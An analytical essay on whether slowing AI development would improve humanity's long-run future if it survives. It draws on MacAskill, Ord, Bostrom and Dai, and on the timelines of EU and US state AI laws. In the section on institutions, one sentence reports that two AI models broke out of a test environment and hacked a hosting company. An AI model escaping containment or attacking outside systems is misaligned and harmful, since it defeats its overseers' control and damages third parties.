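# Whether slowing AI development improves the quality of surviving futures

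## What the question asks

Most people who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) fear that AI will kill humanity or permanently take control from it. Fewer ask how the speed of development would affect the long-run future if humanity survives either way. A slower transition to very powerful AI might make that future better or worse, or only delay it by some years. The question is partly one of moral philosophy, because answering it requires some measure of how good a future is. It is also political, because a slowdown (any deliberate reduction in the pace of the most advanced AI development) changes who makes the major decisions and when.

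The question is whether, and why, a slower transition to superintelligence would lead to a better future, assuming humanity survives either way. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. For example, the change from the AI of 2026 to superintelligence might take two years in one world and fifteen in another, with the same systems at the end and no loss of control in either. People in both worlds must settle who commands the systems, whether a digital mind can be property, and who may claim the resources of other planets and stars. If they have two years, they must do so with the laws, officials and moral opinions they had when the change began, with at most one American presidential election along the way. Fifteen years would include three or four elections and leave time for test cases to reach the highest courts and for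 children who grew up with AI to become voters. But it would also give a ruling party or a rich company more time to entrench itself, and nothing would force people to use the extra years well.

### Survival and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, survival and flourishing. Survival is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of future value this century, whether through extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a loss. It is measured on a scale where extinction is 0 and a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, is 1.

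MacAskill uses illustrative figures, which he describes as close to his own views, of above 80% for survival and below 10% for flourishing. At exactly 80% and 10%, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing every threat to survival.

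The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. It is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S), where S is survival and F is flourishing. If S is 95% and F is 5%, the ratio is 361, but if both are 10%, it is 1 and the two problems are equal in size. MacAskill concedes in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the argument fails for readers who think catastrophe very likely. He bases the high figure for survival on published estimates, including a Metaculus forecast of about 4% for extinction and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risk this century.

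The low figure for flourishing is harder to accept because the essays define amounts of value through gambles. If the expected future is worth 10% of the best one, then a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction would be as good as getting the expected future for certain. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with him, admit that this does not seem intuitively obvious. Even if it is true, it would not follow that anyone may take such a gamble on other people's behalf.

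They believe this mainly because a rich and free society can still lose most of the value it could have achieved through a single moral error. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that harms nobody, in a world where war has ended and nature has been restored. But digital minds might greatly outnumber the humans in such a world, and the law might treat them as software that an owner may alter or switch off at will. If those minds have moral claims, most of the beings in this utopia live far worse than they could have, and the humans might never notice. Giving digital minds full voting rights could be an error too, because they might soon outvote everyone else, and on moral views that prize distinctively human values this could forfeit nearly everything.

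Moorhouse and MacAskill generalise the point by treating the value of a future as a product of many factors. Ten factors at 80% each multiply to about 11%, and a single factor near zero brings the product close to zero even if the others are high. As a historical precedent, they point out that since the agricultural revolution most people have lived among slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and that often even the victims did not see these as wrong.

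Someone who cares mainly that people live as they choose can reject the product model and score the common-sense utopia close to 1. But even someone with this view has to decide whether digital minds count as people, and in the two-year world they would have to decide quickly.

A large gap between actual and possible value does not show that anyone can close it. MacAskill regards doubt about whether anyone can as the strongest argument against his view, and slowing AI is one of many measures he suggests. Comparing the average quality of surviving futures can also mislead. MacAskill points out that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is more likely than most to be uncoordinated and badly run. A slowdown that saved such worlds would therefore lower the average quality of surviving futures without making any of them worse. The fair comparison is between how well the same world turns out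 at each speed, given that it survives at both.

### Early choices and lock-in

Katja Grace makes the shortest case for going slowly on these terms, in a post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. She writes that even if she saw no chance of extinction, it might still be worth putting a lot of care ahead of maximal speed, because many different AI futures are possible and the initial direction may affect the long-term path. The systems that people build now shape the next systems, which shape the ones after. For example, she would expect quite different events to follow if the first roughly human-level AI were a brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software) than if it were a descendant of today's language models. People who push for speed are in effect asking for whichever future can be reached first. Grace thinks humanity may be at a rare point from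 which it could reach very different futures.

Her argument supports the claim that direction matters. It supports delay only if people with more time choose a better direction than people in a rush, and a careful society can still choose badly. It also requires early choices to be hard to reverse. If later generations could change direction, a hasty start would cause a few bad decades but little other harm.

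Lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time, would make them last. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another of MacAskill's essays, takes its definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that moment and far less uncertain afterward. This doesn't require anything to stop changing entirely. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its government might change many times, but which country had won could still matter ages later. Path dependence is the lasting influence of early events on which of several outcomes occurs. On this definition, lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, and no sharp line separates the two.

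MacAskill argues that history's apparent constant flux does not rule out lasting effects, because the causes of that flux may be about to end. Rulers die, and they cannot fix their successors' values or build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after death. Advanced AI could lift each of these limits. A dominant power could train an AI system to understand and uphold a constitution, give it the means of enforcement, store copies in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted. MacAskill's shorter note *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* adds that short periods of entrenchment can turn into longer ones, a dynamic he calls "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a world government sure of staying in power for its first ten years could use that time to acquire the means to stay for many more.

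The economist Robin Hanson objected to an earlier version of this argument. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that only a sudden takeover by a single self-improving AI seems remotely able to impose stable values everywhere forever, and he doubts that such a takeover will happen. Even if it did, he expects competition from alien civilisations in about a billion years. A billion years of the wrong values would still be bad enough for the two-year world. His doubt about sudden takeovers is the more important objection, since MacAskill also assumes that AI will drive explosive technological change. MacAskill expects events this century to remove only about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. If MacAskill is right, the state of laws and values when superintelligence arrives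 is unusually important, but if Hanson is right, people can repair most mistakes afterwards and there is less reason to delay AI for the sake of the future's quality.

### Kinds of slowdown

Proposals to slow AI down differ considerably, and the differences affect what the extra time could do. The most drastic proposal is to halt now. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, and that governments should use the pause to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. The group's scenario AI 2040: Plan A is one model for such a deal.

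Others want a steady, slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for slower gains in capability without halting training or technical progress. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose capping the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Companies could still use as much as they wanted for safety research and for serving outside users, partly because outside access spreads power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes limits based partly on "loss", a measure of how well a newly trained model predicts text. Companies would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.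 In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve. He welcomes shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not measure the effects of the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

Anthropic's first concrete step is small, and the company presents it as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens this to slowing slightly while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid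 self-improvement from the critical level, in which case the waits would add up to twelve weeks. That might help a safety team, but few parliaments could pass a serious law in that time.

A slowdown can also target the intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that lengthening this period would delay many pivotal decisions at once and give people and institutions more time to react. Governments could require safety tests for any AI that takes part in AI research, or companies could keep human decisions essential to each step. Companies could also refrain from pooling their chips once the explosion had begun, since pooling would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. If the explosion spread to factories and power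 plants, countries could agree on how many to build each year. Some of these plans need one country or coalition to have a lead long enough to let it go slowly, and MacAskill warns that this risks creating a single extremely powerful entity.

The last possibility is a halt at roughly human-level AI. Development continues until AI systems can do about what skilled people do, then stops for some years, short of superintelligence, while people put those systems to work. The level is imprecise because a system may outdo every expert at one task and fail at another.

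These proposals would add anywhere from weeks to decades, at different stages of AI development. Five extra years beginning in 2027 would give people today's tools and a fairly calm world, while five in the middle of an intelligence explosion would give them far better tools and far more to decide.

### The pace of AI in late 2026

The discussion has become urgent because AI now speeds up its own development. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal performance data, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace,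 and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

The estimate is imprecise. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. The evidence that progress has sped up looks firmer than the estimate of how much, because Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures by April,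 which it attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A doubling is far from the sudden takeover that Hanson doubts, but it is still enough to matter for institutions. If a legislature took two years to pass a law, AI would make what used to be four years of progress in that time.

Amodei's call in September drew quick support from his competitors. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to adopt his proposal to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Nearly all of this debate concerns accidents, misuse and loss of control. In his case for pacing, Amodei addresses the quality of a surviving future mainly in one remark, that society must have a say in how people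 use AI and that more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing".

### What extra time might do

People disagree about whether more time would improve surviving futures. Those who think it would expect legislatures, courts and voters to catch up with the technology. Some of them also hope for a long reflection, in which humanity would put off irreversible choices while it worked out what is worth doing. Others expect the governments, companies and moral majorities that now dominate to use the time to entrench themselves, so that they meet superintelligence with more power and the same flawed values. A third view is that the same sort of people would make the same choices under the same pressures, only later. Each view could be right about a different slowdown. Two weeks between models is too short for a parliament to change, while fifteen years is long enough for reformers to win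 or for a ruling party to shut them out permanently.

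## How to calculate what a delay is worth

Nobody can say in advance what people would do with extra years before superintelligence, but we can calculate how much those years would have to improve the future to make up for what is lost by waiting. On some assumptions about value, a tiny improvement is enough, while on others even a ten-year delay loses a lot of value.

### The future as an area

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord draws humanity's future as a curve. The horizontal axis is time, from the present at 0 to humanity's end at τ. The height of the curve, v(t), is the value of humanity at time t, which one can think of as value per year. The value of the whole future, V, is the area under the curve, or the average height multiplied by τ. For a classical utilitarian, the height is total happiness at that time minus total suffering. People with other views can add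 knowledge, art, equality or the state of nature, as long as the result is roughly a quantity.

An advancement, in Ord's terms, shifts the curve left by a small amount of time δt, so that v*(t) = v(t + δt) and humanity reaches each later stage δt sooner. If the end date τ stays the same, humanity skips a slice at the start worth about v(0) × δt and gains a slice at the end worth about v(τ) × δt. The area in between doesn't change, so the advancement adds about (v(τ) − v(0)) × δt.

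A delay is an advancement with a negative δt. The curve moves to the right, and Ord fills the gap at the start with a flat line at today's level. A delay of d years adds d years like the present and removes the last d years, for a net loss of about (v(τ) − v(0)) × d. A one-year delay replaces one year at the end with one like the present whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, so the formula does not multiply by the length of the future.

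A delay becomes a gain if it also postpones humanity's end, as Ord explains in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). Some possible endings, such as the death of the sun or an asteroid impact, come at a time that doesn't depend on humanity's progress. Economists call these end times exogenous. Other endings, such as the invention of a weapon that soon kills everyone or slow decay under accumulated bureaucracy, come when humanity reaches a certain stage of development. These end times are endogenous, and progress brings them forward. Ord compares advancing progress in this case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. With a delay, humanity gets d more years like the present, worth v(0) × d, and still has all the later ones.

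In an invented example, a year is worth 1 unit today and 10 units at the end of history, and a delay lasts ten years. If the end date is fixed, the delay adds ten years at today's value but removes ten final years, a net loss of 90 units. If the end also moves back ten years, the delay adds 10 units. If the chance of a fixed end date is p, the expected effect is 10 − 100p, so the delay does harm on average if p is above 10%. Ord gives the same threshold for this ratio and declines to guess which kind of ending is more likely. If final years are a million times as good as present ones, pure postponement (a delay after which everything happens as it would have, only later) is harmful on average when p is above one in a million.

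Ord notes that the reasoning about extinction also applies to a global totalitarian regime that would permanently make life worse than it is now. If a certain technology makes such a regime possible, delaying the technology adds years of life at its present level, unless the regime would come on a fixed date anyway.

Ord's delay holds back science, institutions and morals together, so a slowdown of AI doesn't quite fit his definition. Courts, legislatures and public opinion can keep changing while AI development slows. Ord calls advancing some kinds of progress relative to others "differential progress". He suggests that it may be a reason to advance moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay technology.

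The value of a slowdown therefore combines the loss from later arrival, given by the formula above, with the effect of a possible change in the height of the curve from then on. Ord uses "enhancement" for a change that multiplies the value of every later moment by the same factor γ, which adds (γ − 1) × V. Unlike the loss from a delay, this gain grows with the length of the future. If humanity spends most of its future at about the final level, far above today's, then V is roughly v(τ) × τ, and the gain outweighs the loss from a delay of d years when γ − 1 is larger than d/τ. For a ten-year delay and a future of a million years, the future would have to become better by more than one part in 100,000.

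### What waiting costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) begins with estimates that make any delay in settling space look very bad. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If the stars instead powered computers running digital minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives per second.

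But the loss should be measured as a share of humanity's future, and that share is tiny. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can cause or prevent last years or decades. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By existential risk he means the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. He doesn't spell out the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. If usable resources last at least a billion years and go to waste at a steady rate, a one-year delay loses at most a billionth of them, and a 10-million-year delay loses at most 1%.

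Later estimates of the loss from delay are lower still. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so whoever sets out later can reach fewer of them. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) sets out these limits, and *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) puts the relative loss at about one part in five billion each year. At that rate, it takes 50 million years to lose 1%. Arrival time also matters if settlers live off starlight, because they lose whatever shone before they came. For this case, Ord estimates a yearly loss of 4/R, where R is the radius of the settled region in light years. With a radius of 10 billion light years, that is one part in 2.5 billion.

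Ord returned to the point in a 2026 comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) by Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI and philosophy. Dai argues that humans need a long period of fixing their own flaws before they build extremely powerful technology. Ord replied that this period should ideally last thousands of years. He had calculated millions of years as an upper bound on how long humanity could wait before losing appreciable fractions of its future. If each year of delay loses one part in five billion of that future, a delay of five million years would lose a tenth of one percent.

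These results depend on giving equal weight to value whenever it occurs. Economists often apply a pure time preference, which counts a benefit for less merely because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, a ten-year delay lowers the value of everything after it by about 9.5%, which is nearly 50 million times the loss from receding galaxies. Ord rejects pure time preference here, citing evidence that people are roughly indifferent to the timing of benefits to others and moral arguments for treating people equally whenever they live. He would account separately for the possibility that humanity won't be around to enjoy later benefits, using explicit probabilities.

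The other main assumption is that value adds up over time. Total utilitarianism satisfies it, as do several rival theories, including some on which each extra person alive at a given time adds less value than the last. A theory that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives does not, because the value of a given century then depends on how many people live in all the others. Bostrom thinks his conclusion holds as long as a significant part of what matters adds up this way. But he makes an exception for people who care morally only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. They have a reason to want speed, since many people now alive would die during a long wait. The calculation also leaves out personal freedoms and unbreakable rules.

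Someone can also accept both assumptions and expect a short future. If humanity has only a thousand years left, a ten-year delay loses up to about 1% of the value of those years. A longer wait also means longer exposure to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If these had even a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of ending humanity's prospects, ten more years would reduce the future's expected value by about 1%.

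### When better quality pays for the wait

*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) compares options by S × F, survival times flourishing. The derivation starts with the expected value of the future, which is the chance of survival times the expected value given survival, plus the chance of non-survival times the expected value given non-survival. The second term is close to zero because the paper defines non-survival as an event that all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where a best feasible future is 100%. The first term includes the chance of surviving all later centuries. MacAskill and Trammell assume that present actions don't affect this chance, so it drops out when comparing options.

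Suppose a delay changes the chance of survival from S to S′ and the quality of surviving futures from F to F′, and that the later start loses a fraction c of the value. The delay is worthwhile if S′ × F′ × (1 − c) > S × F. Holding survival fixed (S′ = S) isolates the effect of quality, and the condition becomes F′ > F / (1 − c).

This example uses S = 0.80 and F = 0.10, which are close to MacAskill's illustrative figures. For a ten-year delay at Ord's rate, c is one part in 500 million, and F has to rise from 0.10 to 0.1000000002. With a pure time preference of 1% a year, F has to rise to about 0.11. A rise to 0.11 brings the product to 0.80 × 0.11 = 0.088, which equals 0.88 × 0.10. Making surviving futures a tenth better is therefore worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 88%, which would remove two fifths of the risk.

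If the lost time matters so little, the value of a delay depends almost entirely on its effects on S and F. Those effects can be negative, so the tiny threshold is not in itself an argument for delay. A delay that entrenched a bad government and lowered F from 0.10 to 0.09 would do as much harm as a rise to 0.11 would do good. For someone who accepts Ord's and Bostrom's assumptions, whether a delay raises or lowers quality matters far more than how many years it lasts.

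The improvement also has to last. Ord warns that a true enhancement must be one that would never have happened otherwise, which he considers a serious challenge for many proposals. Suppose a ten-year delay leads to laws that make life 10% better, but people would have adopted the same laws fifty years later without the delay. The benefit is then 10% of fifty years, or five years' worth of value. That is less than the ten years lost to the delay, even if those fifty years are as good as the final ones. If the improvement lasts for a million years and would not have come otherwise, it is worth 100,000 years.

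For this reason, the calculation depends on lock-in, which Ord names as one of the cases that best withstand his challenge. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also uses lock-in to answer the claim that only existential risk has large enough effects to matter in the long run.

### Averages that mislead

A delay can make the future better overall while lowering the average quality of the worlds that survive. In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely worlds, 80 survive without a delay, with an average value of 0.10 and a total value of 8.0. A delay leaves those 80 unchanged and saves 10 more, which are badly run and worth only 0.04 each. The total rises to 8.4, but the average among surviving worlds falls to 8.4 / 90, or about 0.093. Anyone who looked only at quality given survival would conclude that the delay had made the future worse, even though it saved ten worlds without harming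 the others.

The average can also overstate the value of a delay. If the delay instead destroyed ten worlds worth 0.04 each, the average among the remaining 70 would rise to about 0.109, while the total would fall to 7.6.

Philip Trammell argued in *Which world gets saved* (2018) that the worlds someone saves by preventing a particular catastrophe may differ in value from the average world. Suppose nobody knows whether humans will grow peaceful or stay violent. Deflecting an asteroid saves both kinds of world alike, but preventing a nuclear war mostly saves the violent kind, whose long-run future may be much worse.

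In MacAskill and Trammell's example, half of all possible worlds are well run, with flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of existential catastrophe. The other half are badly run, with flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so its expected flourishing is only 1.9%. They compare this with the 10% average across all worlds, but the average among worlds that survive without help is about 12%, because more of the well-run ones survive. Removing all the risk would therefore lower the average flourishing of surviving worlds from 12% to 10%, even though it would raise total expected value from 0.096 to 0.10.

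Comparing the same worlds at both speeds avoids the error. If the delay in the 100-world example raises the 80 original survivors from 0.10 to 0.11 and also saves the ten poor worlds, the total becomes 8.8 + 0.4 = 9.2. Better quality accounts for 0.8 of the 1.2 gain, and extra survival accounts for 0.4.

Real comparisons would also be difficult because countries that manage to agree on a slowdown are probably better at cooperating than those that don't, and they might have handled superintelligence better at any speed. If slowed worlds turned out well, it would be partly because of the traits that made the slowdown possible. Trammell raises a version of this problem as an open question, asking how far success at the intermediate steps should count as evidence that the saved world will go on to do well.

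### Whether returns rise or fall

The calculations so far treat a delay as a single choice, but its value also depends on its length. Dai and MacAskill have disagreed about whether the value of each additional year rises or falls. If it rises, a short pause may achieve little and a long one a great deal. If it falls, the first months are the most valuable and also the easiest to get.

Dai expects increasing returns mainly because several problems may all need solutions. He mentions AI welfare, the concentration of power, and defence against manipulation by AI. To illustrate, he compares a formula for the chance of solving a single problem, f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10), with its fourth power. If x is the delay in years, the chance of failure starts at one half and halves every ten years. The fourth power then gives the chance of solving all four of four such problems, if they are independent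 and equally hard. The last column of the table extends his comparison to ten problems.

| Years of delay | One problem | All of four | All of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 31.6% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 58.6% | 26.3% |
| 30 | 93.8% | 77.2% | 52.4% |

With one problem, each decade of delay adds half as much as the one before: 25 points, then 12.5, then about 6. With four problems, the decades add about 25, 27 and 19 points, so the gain rises a little before it falls. With ten problems, the rise is much larger, from less than 6 points in the first decade to 26 in the third. A single year's delay adds 3.3 points with one problem, 1.9 with four and less than 0.1 with ten.

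Returns eventually diminish in every column. For N problems, each extra year is worth more than the last until the chance of solving each one reaches 1 − 1/N. With four problems, that threshold is 75%, which Dai's formula reaches after ten years. With ten problems, it is 90%, which the formula reaches after about 23 years. Dai's example therefore gives only modest support for increasing returns if there are four problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved at the start. The support is stronger if the problems are more numerous or harder. It is weaker if a partial solution preserves much of the value, or if the problems tend to be solved together, for example by one capable government.

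He gives two more reasons. During a long pause, ways of enhancing human intelligence might become available, and each generation that grew up with them could solve the remaining problems faster. There may also be a threshold of understanding or coordination beyond which humanity makes a nearly optimal decision about AI, perhaps to continue the pause until the risks are acceptable. The final progress needed to reach that threshold would be worth far more than the years of work before it. Both mechanisms require a delay of decades, or at least one that doesn't end just before the threshold is reached.

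MacAskill expects diminishing returns from lengthening an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. He suggests that the value of lengthening it grows no faster than the logarithm of its length. If it grew logarithmically, every doubling would be worth the same, so going from six months to a year would achieve as much as going from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to bring about. He thinks returns probably diminish even faster, because there is nothing more to gain once a problem is completely solved and research tends to bring its largest gains early. Even a short pause would also keep people from being taken by surprise.

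His view is plausible for any single problem, and compatible with Dai's, since Dai's formula for one problem also has diminishing returns. But the logarithm looks doubtful for very short delays. Häggström estimated that Anthropic's two-week waits came to twelve weeks in all. Adding twelve weeks to a six-month explosion lengthens it by a little more than half a doubling, so by the logarithm it would be worth more than half as much as stretching a ten-year transition to twenty years. That might be true for a company deciding who may use its newest model, but it is hard to believe for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

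## Whether law and institutions would catch up

Passing a law is only one of the steps institutions have to take to deal with a new technology, and often not the slowest. Someone has to notice a problem, and enough people with power have to agree that it is one. Legislators then write a rule, an agency hires people who understand the technology, and inspectors enforce the rule against companies that may resist it. Later, someone has to correct the rule's mistakes. A slowdown gives institutions more time for each step, which helps only if lack of time was the obstacle.

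Some legal and institutional changes are held back by a lack of time. Legislatures sit in sessions, elections come at fixed intervals, courts take cases in turn, and engineers need years to agree on a technical standard. A longer transition would let these processes move forward even if nobody made a special effort.

Noticing a problem depends more on information than on time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the European Union's AI law through its parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A duty to report such attacks promptly would have helped more than extra years. Enforcement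 depends mostly on money, legal powers and the will to use them. It is harder to say whether more time would help people reach agreement, because a longer debate brings more evidence and more elections but also more lobbying.

### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that institutions would struggle to keep up with AI-driven research. They ask readers to imagine that everything invented, discovered and founded between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would have walked on the moon by mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took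 part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

Taken literally, this version proves little, because it speeds up everything. If diplomats, voters and judges also lived ten times as fast, history would take the same path, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this and offer another version, in which the century takes its usual hundred years but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Technology advances as much as it really did, but everyone has a tenth of the time to understand it. The ratio that matters is between the speed of technology and the speed of the people governing it, and slowing AI development improves that ratio only if courts, agencies and legislatures keep working at their old pace.

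The argument assumes that AI will speed up technology about tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse base this on the growth of research effort. Human effort grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that AI effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends lasted until it matched human effort. They expect the speed-up to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly, but drugs would still have to go through trials in patients, so a medicines regulator would have more time to adapt than a software regulator.

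It also assumes that institutions can't speed up much. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill said that companies might quickly hand most of their decisions to AI, but that data privacy and procurement rules would hold governments back. He agreed with his host that many people would see handing political power to AI as illegitimate, and he doubted that having Congress sit around the clock would come close to being enough. If he is wrong, and officials learn to use AI as fast as companies do, much of the gap closes without any slowdown.

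The thought experiment shows that a large difference in speed would make serious mistakes more likely, but not that a fast decade would be worse overall, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that it would. The same decade might bring cures and wealth that people would otherwise wait a century for. On the podcast, MacAskill went further and said that he expects the change to be too fast and recommends slowing it. He suggested that economic growth of about 10% a year, which China reached at its fastest, might be a good pace.

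### How long AI laws have taken

The European Union's AI Act is the longest-running test of how quickly institutions can respond to AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. The adopted law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), staggered its duties over three years. Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and many of the heaviest duties were due in August 2026. Those duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications or scores exams, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

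The EU postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission proposed a package of changes in November 2025, and member governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. If there are no further delays, the last of these duties will start more than seven years after the law was first proposed.

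Lawmakers attributed the postponement in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) to delays in writing the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and in setting up the national bodies meant to oversee those companies. 高 reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

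A slowdown can leave the law less far behind AI even if it makes no institution work faster. Supporters of a slowdown can cite these delays as evidence that Europe plainly needed more time. Sceptics can reply that committees and ministries had two years after the law came into force, did not finish, and then gave themselves more. There is little sign that the speed of AI held them up, and they might well have been just as late if AI had moved at half the speed. But the technology would then have moved only half as far beyond the rules.

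The AI Act will have taken six years and eight months to get from the proposal to the first high-risk duties. If technology moved ten times as fast as it did in the twentieth century, that delay would be like proposing rules for the technology of 1925 and first applying them to the technology of 1992. At half that speed, the second date would be about 1958. The gap would be much smaller, but the rules would still be badly out of date.

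American states have moved faster, partly by asking for less. California's governor vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and signed a milder one, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. Illinois modelled its law on the other two, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. All three rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The dates of their main provisions, including those that Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives, look like this next to Europe's:

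| Law | Adopted or signed | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | February 2025 (bans); December 2027 and August 2028 (high-risk systems) |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027; independent audits from 2028 |

The later laws are somewhat stricter. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois added yearly outside audits, and its bill passed with broad support (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The three states appear to have learned from each other, improving on each other's work in under a year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against New York's RAISE Act for a year, then announced their support a month after the governor signed it, according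 to a Taiwanese news report (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*). But Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by early November 2026.

Staffing lags behind the laws. The New York office that will oversee the RAISE Act got its first full-time employee in September 2026, about nine months after the act was signed, 張 reported. The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, six weeks before the law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In August, when the EU gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models, the European unit that evaluates them had 36 people, Stan reported.

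The EU's AI Office acted quickly once it had that power. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes how the first formal requests went out within about three weeks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of safety incidents. The newsletter also summarises an open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. Hiring and training experts who can do that takes years, so extra time would help, provided that someone pays for them.

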